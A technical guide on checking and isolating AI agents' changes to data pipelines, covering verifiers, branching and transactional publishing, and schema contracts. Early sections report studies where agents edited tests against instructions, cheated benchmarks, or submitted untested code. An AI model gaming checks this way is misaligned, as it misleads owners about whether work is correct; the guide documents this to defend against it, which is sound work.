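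The agent's checks may also be too general. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that wrote engineering simulations and accepted them because certain general properties held. One program passed the agent's tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. A test that daily revenue is never negative would have the same weakness. In 15 cases (6.0%), the agent changed its program after testing and submitted it without testing again. The owner should therefore run the verifier on the exact version of the branch that will be merged, regardless of which tests the agent has already run.

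Having a model write the tests from the request alone, before any code exists, is not enough. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tried this with four models and ran the tests against a correct implementation written by people. Depending on the model, 30% to 56% of the test suites accepted the correct implementation, and the suites rejected 13% to 84% of wrong implementations. Claude Fable 5's suites were the most likely to accept correct code but rejected only 13% of wrong code, though the 13% figure is based on just seven projects.

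An agent can still draft the criteria, and its draft may include cases the owner missed. The owner then has to compare the draft with the request and decide which criteria to keep.

### Passing without doing the task

Agents sometimes satisfy a check in a way the owner clearly didn't intend. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. The agents were supposed to follow the instructions, so they couldn't pass the tests honestly. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the larger tasks in one version of the benchmark and 54% in another. Some agents edited the tests after being explicitly told not to.

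These rates come from 2025 models in an artificial situation, so they don't show how often an agent cheats on ordinary work. But an owner whose verifier contains a mistake creates much the same situation by accident.

Newer models still have this problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent program. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, as they would if nobody examined how the agent passed. METR considers neither figure robust.

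Zhong and colleagues also tested some defences against cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from passing by editing them, and the agents did about as well as before on the original, solvable tasks, but they could still cheat in other ways. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but made the agents worse at the solvable tasks. Stricter wording helped greatly on the smaller tasks, where GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, but much less on the larger ones.

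Another easy defence is to let the agent stop and flag a faulty task for a person. When agents had this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on one version of the larger tasks dropped from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An owner can include the option among the permitted actions, so that an agent that finds two criteria in conflict can report the problem instead of cheating.

The verifier should be stored outside the branch, somewhere the agent has no write permission. If the agent needs a copy to work with, the owner's program should still run the original.

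### Visible, held-back and independent checks

Showing the agent a check lets it find and correct its own mistakes, but after several rounds of correction, a pass is weaker evidence that the code is correct. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 30 large programming tasks. The agents could run visible tests of individual features any number of times. Held-back tests then combined those features. For a database, one visible test might cover joining tables and another grouping rows, while a held-back test would do both in one query. The held-back tests added no new requirements, and a reference program for each task passed both sets.

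Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but results on the held-back tests varied widely. On tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, the gap between the two pass rates was as large as 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, where a program passed all the visible tests and none of the held-back ones. Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap.

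Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which probably overstates the amount of cheating. Some agents did memorise the visible tests, but a program whose features work separately but fail when combined may just have bugs. The size of the gap matters more to an owner than whether cheating or bugs caused it.

Who writes a check is a separate question from whether the agent can see it. A colleague in finance who writes a check from the request, without seeing the agent's code, can catch a misunderstanding that the agent would repeat in its own test. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), every test the agent wrote passed, but the tool it produced could build little more than a simple C program. Trying the tool on real software exposed the missing features, and adding them took about another week.

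| Kind of check | What the owner gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the agent | The agent can correct itself before handing over its work | The agent may fit its work to the check, so a pass is weaker evidence |
| Held back | A pass suggests that the work holds beyond the examples the agent saw | The agent can't use it to improve, and each failure the owner explains makes it partly visible |
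| Independently written | A mistake in the agent's reading of the request is less likely to appear in the check too | Somebody who knows the business has to spend time on it, and may read the request differently |

The owner of the orders pipeline could give the agent every criterion in writing, including the rule on partial refunds, because withholding a requirement would only test whether the agent could guess it. The owner could still hold back finance's total for the year and a short list of orders whose correct treatment is known.

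### Criteria that reject correct work

A verifier can also be too strict, and expert review doesn't reliably prevent this. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests that decide whether a fix is correct. OpenAI assembled it in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because the audit concentrated on problems that models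 tended to fail. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the set would be flawed.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

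OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement benchmark. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

Both mistakes are easy to make with tables. A verifier for the orders pipeline would be too narrow if it required an intermediate table with a particular name, or exactly 1,000,000 rows when a late order could legitimately bring the count to 1,000,001. It would be too wide if it required a separate table of cancelled orders that wasn't in the request. As described earlier, ELT-Bench rejected a growth rate because it was a fraction instead of a percentage. An agent may damage correct code to pass such a check, and an owner who sees too many false alarms may start to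 ignore the real ones.

Verifiers written by agents are especially prone to rejecting correct work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks, then ran the verifiers on 4,993 solutions already known to be right or wrong. When all the models used the same agent program, GPT-6 Astra came first, with verifiers that rejected 94.6% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the right ones. Every model was better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. On tasks judged largely by the state the agent left behind, which most resemble checking tables, the models accepted only 27.7% of right solutions on average.

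Most of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything. In a banking task, the agent wrote a list of allowed operations that left out a harmless query the task permitted, so its verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. The agent had never confirmed that a complete, correct solution would pass.

### Testing the verifier first

The remedy is to run the verifier on tables that the owner already knows to be correct or incorrect. At least one must be correct, such as a month that finance has closed and checked, or a dozen orders worked out by hand. The current production table is a risky choice unless somebody has checked it. The owner then makes copies of the correct table and puts a known error in each.

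| Test branch | Correct verdict | Criteria that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tables | Accept | None |
| Correct tables with the rows reordered and a harmless extra column | Accept | None |
| Fault 1 | Reject | Key, total |
| Fault 2 | Reject | Rows to keep, total |
| Amounts in cents | Reject | Measure, total |
| One free order repeated | Reject | Key |
| One free order missing | Reject | Rows to keep |
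| Correct tables, but duplicate customers deleted from the source | Reject | Unchanged tables |
| `daily_revenue` missing | Reject | The verifier cannot finish |

The second row guards against a verifier that accepts only one exact version of the right answer. The free orders are included because one fault can fail several checks. Fault 1 breaks both the key and the total, so the verifier would still reject it if the key check did nothing. Repeating a $0 order leaves the revenue unchanged, so only the key check can catch it.

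Yin and colleagues used a similar method to audit the verifiers that came with their source benchmarks. They ran each verifier on every known solution and compared the verdicts with the expected ones, then ran it again to confirm the verdicts didn't change. They made sure the known solutions would expose a verifier that always accepted, always rejected, or accepted only the reference solution. They also used mutation testing, in which they altered one check in the verifier at a time and required at least one verdict to change. An owner can do this by switching off one criterion at a time. If every test branch still gets the same verdict, either that criterion does nothing or the owner needs another test branch.

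After this audit, they discarded 45 of the 267 tasks they started with, all from published benchmarks. They discarded 35 of the 45 because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. The last row of the table tests for this mistake by confirming that a check that could not run leads to a rejection.

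## Running the agent's work where it cannot change production

The verifier needs finished tables to inspect, but if the agent writes them straight into production, the finance team may read them before the verifier has run. Data engineers usually avoid this with a pattern called write-audit-publish. The pipeline writes its output to an isolated copy, a program checks the copy, and one operation then makes it the production version. If the check fails, production stays unchanged.

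### Write-audit-publish for one table

Apache Iceberg's *Branching and Tagging* gives the steps for a single table. Iceberg is an open format for the layer of a lakehouse that tracks each table's files. Every write creates a new version of the table, called a snapshot. A branch is a named pointer to a snapshot, and the production branch is `main`. For `clean_orders`, the steps would be:

1. The owner turns on the table setting that allows audited writes.
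2. The owner creates a branch called `audit-branch` from the current production snapshot and sets it to expire after seven days.
3. The agent's session writes to that branch. Anyone who queries `clean_orders` in the ordinary way still gets the old rows.
4. The verifier queries the branch, for example to count repeated order numbers.
5. If the verifier accepts the branch, the owner runs a command called `fast_forward`, which moves `main` to the branch's newest snapshot.

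If the agent's code contains Fault 1, step 4 exposes it and the owner never runs step 5.

This isolates the table's rows but not its columns, because all of an Iceberg table's branches share one schema (the list of columns and their types). Palantir's *Branch isolation in Foundry's Iceberg catalog* explains that a schema change made on a branch immediately affects everyone who reads `main`. An agent that drops a currency column on `audit-branch` could therefore break a finance report before anyone has checked the agent's work.

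Palantir's Foundry keeps a separate schema for each branch, but `fast_forward` doesn't carry that schema over to `main`, so Palantir tells users to merge the code and rebuild the table there. The verifier hasn't checked the rebuilt table, so the owner has to run the verifier again. On standard Iceberg, a simple precaution is to have the agent write any table with changed columns under a new name.

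### When a run fails between two tables

Iceberg guarantees that a write to one table takes effect completely or not at all, but most pipelines write several tables. Sheng and colleagues describe a pipeline in which a table called Parent feeds Child, which feeds Grandchild. One run updates all three tables, but the next crashes after updating only Parent. Production then holds a new Parent with an old Child and Grandchild. Each table is valid on its own, and a dashboard can't detect that they come from different runs.

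This can happen even when the agent's code is right. Suppose production contains Fault 1, so both tables give revenue of $50.5 million. An agent writes a correct fix, but the run crashes after it replaces `clean_orders` with the correct 1,000,000 rows and before it rebuilds `daily_revenue`. An analyst who adds up `clean_orders` now gets $50.0 million, while the dashboard still shows $50.5 million.

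Engineers can write code that undoes a pipeline's finished steps when a later step fails. Prefect, a tool for running pipelines, supports this, but Sheng and colleagues note that Prefect doesn't control the tables, so the engineers must work out how to restore each one. The undo code can also fail, and until it finishes, anyone reading the tables can see a mixture of updated and old ones.

Bauplan's answer is to treat the whole run as one transaction. When someone starts a run on a branch B, which is usually `main`, the platform does the following:

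1. It creates a temporary branch, B′, from B.
2. It runs the pipeline and writes every table to B′.
3. It runs the data tests and the owner's verifier on B′.
4. If neither the code nor a check has failed, it merges B′ into B in one operation and deletes B′. Otherwise it leaves B alone and keeps B′.

With this protocol, the crash would leave the new `clean_orders` on B′, where an engineer can query it to find out what went wrong. Until a complete run succeeds, the dashboard and the analyst would both still get $50.5 million, which is wrong but at least consistent.

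The extra branch and merge add some overhead, which Sheng and colleagues consider acceptable for pipelines that spend most of their time reading files and computing, but less so for systems that make very frequent small updates.

### Why a branch costs little

Copying a whole lakehouse for every attempt would be slow and expensive. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how Bauplan's versioning layer avoids this copying. A commit lists the current snapshot of every table. A branch points to a commit, so creating a branch only adds a pointer to an existing commit.

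The platform stores new data only when somebody writes to the branch. If an agent appends 3,000 orders to a table of a million, the platform writes files for those 3,000, and the branch's new snapshot lists them alongside the existing files. This technique is called copy-on-write. A merge is cheap for the same reason, since it changes which files the catalogue lists for production and moves no data. (The catalogue is the database that records where each table's current version is.)

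A branch saves less when a pipeline replaces a table instead of adding to it. A full rebuild of `clean_orders` on a branch stores another million rows and takes as much computing as a production run. Forgotten branches also take up space, because Iceberg keeps every file that a branch still refers to. According to Apache Iceberg's *Spark Procedures*, branches never expire by default, so an owner whose agents create many of them should set an age limit.

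Commits also let a reader query several tables from the same version, which an atomic merge alone does not guarantee. Suppose a dashboard queries `clean_orders` before a merge and `daily_revenue` after it. Each query reads a valid production table, but the two tables come from different versions. To avoid this, the dashboard needs to name the same commit in both queries, which GitLake allows.

The GitLake paper reports that creating a branch in production takes about 80 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, even with hundreds of thousands of new branches a week. About one in 10,000 merge attempts hits a conflict, meaning that two branches changed the same thing in different ways. In their own benchmark, Sheng and colleagues also found that comparable copying features in Snowflake and Databricks were 100 times slower.

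These numbers come from the vendor, and the paper gives few details about how they were measured. It counts hundreds of thousands of branches in total, whereas the company's earlier paper, from January 2026, claimed millions. The 80-millisecond figure is believable because the operation only adds a small record to a database. The conflict rate is harder to interpret. The paper attributes it to the use of code to generate the tables, which means a conflict occurs only when two people or agents change the same code at once. But a merge without a conflict can still produce a wrong result.

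### How an unfinished run can still reach production

Sheng and colleagues tested their protocol with Alloy, a language for describing how a system can change. Alloy comes with a program that searches small examples for one that breaks a stated rule. Their model has tables, snapshots, commits and branches, and the only possible change is a write to one table, which creates a new commit. A run is a series of these writes that either finishes or fails. They assumed that writes to single tables work correctly and used the model to check whether branches are enough to make a whole run atomic.

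They aren't, because anyone can create a branch from the one that a failed run leaves behind. In the orders pipeline, the failure could unfold like this:

1. A run starts on temporary branch B′, writes the corrected `clean_orders`, and crashes before `daily_revenue`. The platform keeps B′ for debugging, and production is untouched.
2. A second agent, which needs order data for a new table of revenue by country, finds B′ and creates its own branch from it.
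3. The second agent's run succeeds and builds `revenue_by_country` from the corrected orders.
4. The platform merges the second agent's branch into `main`. The merge includes every change on that branch that production lacks, and one of those is the new `clean_orders` from the failed run.

In production, `clean_orders` now totals $50.0 million and `daily_revenue` totals $50.5 million, which is the mixture the protocol was meant to prevent. This happened even though nobody broke a rule and the second agent's own table is correct.

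One counterexample is enough to prove the protocol unsafe, even though a search like this covers only small examples of a simplified system and could not have proved it safe. The finding is more credible because it counts against the authors' own product.

The obvious remedy is to hide the branch as soon as its run fails, as transactional databases such as Postgres do with unfinished work, but engineers could then no longer query the faulty tables. Agents would also have to repeat steps that had succeeded. If `clean_orders` took three hours to build and only the code for `daily_revenue` was wrong, an agent that could start from the failed branch would correct that code and run only the last step, instead of spending another three hours rebuilding `clean_orders`.

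A rule against branching from another branch would also block the second agent, but it would stop agents from trying several variations on the same unfinished work. The GitLake paper expresses doubt that this is the right solution and leaves the question for future work.

As a compromise, the platform could keep the failed branch readable but refuse to merge any branch built on it. It could make an exception once a later run has completed all the remaining tables and the verifier has passed every table from the original run. The platform would have to record which branches descend from failed runs. The exception is also safe only if the source data hasn't changed since the failed run read it.

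An owner who can't change the platform can still add a check to the verifier. If the check requires `clean_orders` and `daily_revenue` to have the same total, the verifier will reject the second agent's branch, even though that agent touched neither table.

### Comparing ways to isolate the tables

All the common methods keep unfinished work away from production. They differ mainly in how much they can publish at once.

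Iceberg's `fast_forward` command works on one table at a time. An owner who publishes `clean_orders` and then `daily_revenue` runs it twice, and anyone who queries both tables between the two runs sees the new `clean_orders` with the old `daily_revenue`. Ye and Gallardo (2025), an Iceberg committee member and an Amazon engineer, state that Iceberg can commit to several tables atomically through catalogues such as Apache Polaris. The owner should confirm that the pipeline tool uses this feature.

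Nessie is an open-source catalogue whose branches cover all of its tables. Project Nessie's *Transactions* explains that an engineer can make a series of writes on a branch and then merge it to expose them all at once, even if the tool that made the writes doesn't support transactions across tables. Branches complicate maintenance because they share files. A clean-up that considers only one branch could delete files that another still needs, and Apache Iceberg warns users to consult Nessie's instructions before running a clean-up.

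lakeFS applies the same idea to files of any kind. This helps when a pipeline also produces images or a trained model that must match its tables. Katz (2026), in *Trust, But Verify*, describes "pre-merge hooks", programs that lakeFS runs before a merge and that can block it, which is a natural place for a verifier. Katz works at lakeFS and presents it as the missing piece for agents that work on data, but Nessie and Bauplan offer much the same branches and merges for tables.

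In January 2026, Sheng and colleagues wrote that neither Snowflake nor Databricks had a ready-made way to run a pipeline as a transaction. In March, Databricks announced a public preview of transactions across several tables (Databricks Community, 2026). Its current documentation, *Transactions*, describes a block of SQL statements that either all take effect or all roll back, and an engineer can make the block roll back when a validation rule fails. GitLake's later, narrower claim that these platforms lack transactions for pipelines in several languages still seems fair for Databricks, because its transactions wrap SQL statements.

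A Databricks transaction is also limited to 100 tables and cannot create, alter or drop tables. A transaction that an engineer controls by hand rolls back after ten minutes without activity, which leaves little time to review a table. If a pipeline includes Python or needs human review, its owner can build and check the tables in a staging area and use the transaction only to copy the accepted rows into production.

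Warehouses also offer clones, which are copies of tables that initially share the original's storage. A clone gives the agent realistic data to work on, but the owner needs another step to get the results into production.

An older method needs no special features. The pipeline writes to a staging schema (here, a named group of tables), and the owner swaps it with the production schema after the checks. If the warehouse can exchange two whole schemas in one transaction, every table changes together and readers don't see a mixture of old and new tables. If the owner has to rename the tables one by one, a crash halfway leaves the same mixture as the failed run. Databricks doesn't allow tables to be altered inside a transaction, so the renames can't be grouped into one.

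| Method | What one operation can publish | What remains separate |
|---|---|---|
| Iceberg branches | One table | Every other table, and schema changes, which reach `main` immediately |
| Nessie | All the changed tables on a branch | Anything outside the catalogue |
| lakeFS | All the changed files on a branch | Anything outside the repository |
| Bauplan runs | Every table the run writes | Work built on a failed run's branch, which can bring in part of that run |
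| Databricks transactions | Changes to rows in up to 100 tables | Creating, altering or dropping tables |
| Warehouse clones | Nothing | The whole publishing step |
| Swapped staging schema | Every table, if the warehouse swaps schemas in one transaction | Each table, if the owner renames them one at a time |

Gilo (2026) argues in *Iceberg Branching Best Practices for Reliable Data Operations* that branching a single table isn't enough when the results are right only if several tables change together. Gilo works at lakeFS, which sells the alternative, but the rule follows from how Iceberg works. An owner can test any of these methods by stopping a trial run after its first table and then querying production.

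### When production changes between the check and the merge

A verifier checks a branch at one moment. If production changes before the merge, the merge may produce a combination of tables that nobody has checked.

Suppose `clean_orders` and `daily_revenue` both total $50.0 million in production. An agent adds `revenue_by_country` on its branch, and the verifier confirms that the countries add up to $50.0 million. Meanwhile, a colleague discovers that 4,000 of the orders were tests, removes them on another branch, and rebuilds `daily_revenue`. Both tables on that branch now total $49.8 million. The colleague's branch passes its checks and merges first, and then the agent's branch merges. Production now shows $49.8 million by day and $50.0 million by country, although each branch was consistent when the verifier accepted it.

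The merge raises no conflict because the two branches changed different tables. Under lakeFS's published merge rules, the program compares each file in the two branches with its version in their most recent common ancestor. If only one branch has changed a file, the merge keeps the change. It reports a conflict only if both branches changed the same file differently, or if one changed a file that the other deleted. The program has no information about which tables the agent used to calculate another table.

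lakeFS also has an option called `source-wins`, which settles every conflict in favour of the incoming branch. An agent with permission to use it could overwrite a colleague's correction without either of them noticing, so an owner should disallow it for merges into production.

The safest rule is to merge only if production hasn't changed since the branch started. If it has, the owner brings the new production tables into the branch, reruns the pipeline and the verifier, and tries the merge again. In the example, the rerun would rebuild `revenue_by_country` from the smaller set of orders, and both totals would be $49.8 million.

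This works well when production changes rarely. If the rerun and checks take 20 minutes and other changes arrive at random about once an hour, production will change during 28% of attempts. With a change every ten minutes on average, that rises to 86%, and the agent's work may wait a long time. The owner can instead queue merges and let each one finish its checks before the next begins, which guarantees progress but makes everyone wait.

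A narrower rule is to pin only the tables that the work depends on. The agent's branch read `clean_orders`, so the merge goes ahead only if `clean_orders` is still at the same version, and a change to the marketing tables doesn't block it. Project Nessie supports this by letting a commit list tables that must not have changed, and the commit fails if any of them has. But according to its documentation, most tools don't use this feature yet.

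Databricks' conflict check is weaker here. It examines only the tables that a transaction wrote, so a change to a table that the transaction only read doesn't stop the commit. An owner on Databricks could record the version of each source table before the run, then check just before committing that the versions haven't changed. A source table could still change in the short gap between that check and the commit, unless the owner also blocks other writes to the source tables until the commit finishes.

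The agent can also write to its branch after the verifier has finished, and merging the branch by name would then include unchecked work. To prevent this, the owner can remove the agent's write permission before the check starts, or merge the exact commit that passed on platforms that allow it, such as lakeFS.

### What isolation doesn't prevent

A transactional run will still publish any wrong table that the verifier accepts. A branch also isolates only the tables. If the orders pipeline ends by emailing every customer whose refund has gone through, a trial run on a branch sends real emails, and deleting the branch doesn't recall them. The same applies to code that charges a card, calls another company's service or writes to a database outside the lakehouse. A rollback can leave traces inside the platform too. Databricks notes that its record of which tables a transaction read and wrote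 remains afterwards.

Tagliabue and colleagues describe how Bauplan limits such effects. Each function runs in its own container with no access to the public internet, so the step that sends emails would fail. The platform can also reject any declared package that isn't on an approved list. They conclude that no agent can install a dangerous package. That claim is too strong, because an approved package may have a security flaw or a later release may contain malicious code. Approving exact versions reduces the risk.

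Even if the pipeline has no internet access, the agent may still send data outside the company. The agent reads query results to decide what to do next, and unless the company hosts the model itself, those results go to the model's provider. The owner should therefore give the agent access only to tables that it needs and whose data the provider is allowed to receive.

The agent's credentials should allow only the actions permitted in the acceptance criteria, so that it cannot merge into production. Gilo recommends locking production so that only controlled merges can change it. The agent also shouldn't have direct access to the file storage. Branches and production share files under copy-on-write, so an agent that deleted files to clean up its branch could destroy production tables.

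Permissions like these determine which tables an agent may read, but not what it may do with the contents. An agent that is allowed to read every order could build a table showing what one named customer bought, and merging that table would make it available to everyone who reads production. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built Data Flow Control to address this problem. The owner writes rules about how one table's rows may contribute to another's. In DAPLab's example, an agent fills in tax deductions from a table of receipts. One rule requires every expense to come from an actual receipt, and another removes any meal deducted at more than 50%. The system adds these rules to each query before the database runs it. This increased one benchmark query's running time from 100 to 100.11 milliseconds.

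DAPLab also asked two language models to judge whether queries broke the rule about meals. Neither got more than 50% right, and GPT 5.5 reached that score by rejecting every query. There were only ten queries per setting, half of them compliant, and the group was promoting its own alternative, so this is weak evidence about models in general. Data Flow Control doesn't yet follow data through several steps, so an agent could escape the rules by copying the receipts into an intermediate table and building the expenses from there.

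## Checking schemas, types and single operations

A pipeline step works only if the previous step delivers the columns it reads. A contract records this requirement by listing the table's columns, the type of each (whole number, decimal, text or date) and its nullability (whether it may contain empty cells). The step that produces the table and the steps that read it must all follow the contract. A program can compare a table with its contract without knowledge of the business, so these checks usually take an owner the least effort to run.

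*Not Your Usual Type(s)* (Montana, Marc and colleagues, 2026) reports that mismatches between steps have been a recurring cause of failure across millions of jobs on Bauplan's platform. All four authors work at Bauplan Labs, and they don't give counts of these failures.

### A customer number that becomes a decimal

The change from whole numbers to decimals mentioned earlier could affect the customer numbers in the orders pipeline. Suppose the shop's system starts exporting 1042 as 1042.0. The first step still runs because it keeps the valid orders and copies the customer numbers without using them. The second step looks up each number in the customer table, where they are still stored as whole numbers. Its data library cannot match a decimal column with a whole-number column, so the run crashes.

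The same change can also cause a silent error. If the second step converted both columns to text first, "1042.0" would not equal "1042", and the join would match no customers.

Sheng and colleagues identify three moments at which a platform can catch a mismatch like this. Their rule is that the platform should catch each error at the earliest moment it can.

The earliest check happens in the editor, while the agent is still writing. A type checker, which reads code without running it, can flag a Python step that uses a table in an unsupported way. On Bauplan this works only for Python, and contracts on SQL steps apply later. The type checker also can't detect that the customer numbers have changed type, because the catalogue, not the code, records the current type of a source column.

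The platform can catch the change when it builds the plan, before any step has run. It looks up the orders table in the catalogue, finds that `customer_id` is now a decimal, and rejects the run because the first step's contract requires a whole number. It also compares the contracts of neighbouring steps, and the plan fails if one step no longer declares a column that the next one needs.

The last check happens when the worker, the machine running a step, has the result in memory but hasn't saved it. The worker compares the actual output with the contract and rejects the output if a column is missing, unexpected or of the wrong type. This check is necessary because a contract only states what the code is supposed to return. An agent's Python function might declare whole customer numbers but return decimals, and the plan would still pass because all the declarations agree.

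An agent can also remove a mismatch by editing the contracts. If it changes `customer_id` to a decimal in all of them, the plan is consistent again, but the problem moves to whatever reads the final table. The owner should therefore control the contracts for the source and final tables, and let the agent write only those in between.

### Inheriting and narrowing columns

A step usually passes most of its columns along unchanged. Sheng and colleagues let a contract inherit a column from an earlier one, so that the two can't drift apart. A contract can also narrow a column, which means allowing fewer values than before. In their notation, two contracts for the orders pipeline might look like this:

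```python
class OrdersWithCountry(BauplanSchema):
    order_id: int
    item_count: float            # for example 3.0
    country: UNION(str, None)    # may be empty

class CleanOrders(BauplanSchema):
    order_id = OrdersWithCountry.order_id         # inherited
    item_count: int                               # narrowed to whole numbers
    country = OrdersWithCountry.country[NotNull]  # narrowed: no empty cells
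```

The step that produces `CleanOrders` must convert `item_count` explicitly. A reviewer can then see the conversion, but it may still lose data. If an item sold by weight has a count of 2.5, converting it to a whole number loses half a unit, and the result still satisfies the contract.

Narrowing `country` is riskier. The step can meet the contract's new condition by finding the missing countries, filling in a placeholder, or deleting every order without a country. Deletion lowers reported revenue, but an agent trying to get rid of an error message may well choose it because it takes one line of code.

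Inherited columns also help when two tables use the same name for different things. In Montana and colleagues' example, two tables of Titanic passengers both have a ticket class column, but one covers only first and second class. The contract for a joined table can declare which table's column it inherits. In the orders pipeline, the same method could distinguish an `amount` before refunds from an `amount` after them. But if both columns are decimals and the agent's code picks the wrong one, the worker's type check would still pass, because the result has the right name and type.

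### What the code can prove without the data

Some properties follow from the code and the types of its inputs. A program that parses a SQL query can work out the name and type of every output column, and whether the columns the query refers to exist.

Sometimes it can establish nullability too. Montana and colleagues give the example of a query that counts the rows for each value of a column. If that column has no empty cells in the input, it has none in the output. A join that keeps every order can introduce empty cells, because an order without a matching customer gets an empty country even if every customer record has one. Bauplan doesn't yet prove such properties automatically, but Montana and colleagues expect it to soon. When a proof exists, the worker can skip the corresponding check and save some computing.

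Python steps are harder to analyse because a function can do almost anything to a table, so the worker has to examine the result. The worker also has to check the data itself to find out whether a source column contains empty cells today or an order has an unexpected status.

A check that reads only code and types can often prove only a conditional statement. For example, it could derive from the query that the join in `clean_orders` returns at most one row per order if every customer number appears only once in the customer table. But 2,000 customers appear twice, so the condition is false. Only a check that reads the table can find this and so detect Fault 1.

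### How dbt and Dagster compare

In dbt, an owner can attach a contract to a model, dbt's name for a step. dbt Labs' *contract* explains that before dbt creates the table, it checks the names and types of the columns the query will return against the contract. If the contract declares `customer_id` as a whole number and the query returns text, the build stops with an error that gives the column name and both types.

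These contracts don't cover Python models or source tables, and they don't check a number's precision. On some platforms a column declared just as "numeric" holds only whole numbers, so the owner should specify the decimal places, or the order amounts could lose their cents.

A dbt contract can also include constraints, such as declaring `order_id` a primary key, which means that it is never empty and never repeats. This prevents Fault 1 only if the database enforces uniqueness. According to dbt Labs' *constraints*, Snowflake, BigQuery, Redshift and Databricks accept the declaration without enforcing uniqueness, so `clean_orders` would still build there with its 10,000 repeated order numbers. Postgres does enforce it and would reject the table. On Databricks, dbt also doesn't check column types, and a table that breaks a constraint stays in the warehouse.

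dbt v2, which dbt Labs announced in September 2026, can check code much earlier than the previous version. That version ran models one at a time, so an error in the fifth might appear only after dbt had built the first four. dbt Labs' *About static analysis* describes a strict mode that analyses every query in the pipeline before running any of them. This narrows the gap that Montana and colleagues describe between dbt and Bauplan, although dbt's analysis covers only SQL.

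Baseline, the default mode, doesn't detect type errors and reports the problems it does find as warnings. dbt Labs' *Optimize static analysis for development and deployment* recommends strict mode for development and baseline for deployment, where baseline saves time and blocks fewer jobs. That is reasonable for code somebody has already checked, but an agent's unreviewed work should pass strict mode before promotion, because baseline's warnings don't stop a merge.

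An agent can also weaken the analysis by accident. dbt Labs' *static_analysis* explains that turning the analysis off for one model turns it off for every model downstream. If an agent does this because dbt can't interpret one function, all of those models lose their type checks. The owner can prevent this by running the check with a command-line option that forces strict mode and overrides the agent's settings.

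Dagster, another tool for running pipelines, checks a table later, once it exists, as *Testing assets with asset checks* explains. (Prefect has acquired Dagster, but Dagster says there is no plan to discontinue it.) Dagster's *Data contracts with asset checks* shows how to compare the table's actual columns with a contract. An owner can mark a check as blocking, so that later steps wait for it to finish. This helps keep bad data from spreading through the pipeline, but anyone who queries the table directly can still read that data unless the run takes place on a branch.

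| Tool | When it finds a wrong column type | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bauplan | In the editor, at planning, or before saving | SQL and Python, though only Python in the editor |
| dbt contracts | Just before dbt creates the table | SQL, but not column types on Databricks |
| dbt v2, strict mode | Before any step runs | SQL |
| Dagster checks | After the step has saved its table | Any table Dagster manages |

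### RADAR: comparing operations with observed data

RADAR, a research system from September 2026, compares each operation with what the agent has already observed about the data, whereas a contract compares a table with what somebody declared about it. Yan, Deng and colleagues (*Fail Loudly*, 2026) built RADAR for agents that answer questions from collections of files. This is a smaller job than building a pipeline, but these agents still load, filter and join tables.

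Yan and colleagues also audited DS-STAR, an earlier agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans. Of its runs on three benchmarks, 580 scored zero, and 405 of those (69.8%) were silent errors.

RADAR works in three stages:

1. It profiles each file and records the columns, some of the values and their location. It also records whether it read everything or only part of the file. A language model then selects the files that seem relevant to the question.
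2. The agent works through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, listing a column's values, running a query or submitting an answer. For each query, the agent must name the input tables, and RADAR records the resulting columns and row count.
3. Before running a query, RADAR looks for conflicts between the query and these records. If it finds one, it rejects the query and returns the evidence with hints for a correction. If it lacks the observations that a rule requires, it skips that rule.

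One rule concerns filters. Suppose an agent keeps the rows where the country is "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". The filter would match nothing, so RADAR rejects it and shows the agent the two values. It does this only when it has a complete list of the column's values. If *d* is the number of distinct non-empty values in the column, *L* is the list RADAR has, and *τ* is the maximum length it accepts, the list is complete when

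0 < *d* ≤ *τ* and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*

In other words, the list must have exactly as many entries as the column has distinct values, with no repeats.

A preview of a few rows can't show that a value is absent from the whole table. If 2% of orders are partially refunded, a random preview of 20 orders will contain none of them about two-thirds of the time. A rule that relied on the preview would then reject a correct filter for "partially refunded", and the agent might remove the filter in response, which would create Fault 2.

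Even a complete list describes only today's data. A daily pipeline may need to handle a status that no order has yet, and RADAR's rule would reject a filter for it. This matters less when an agent is answering a single question, but a pipeline owner who adopts the rule should allow exceptions.

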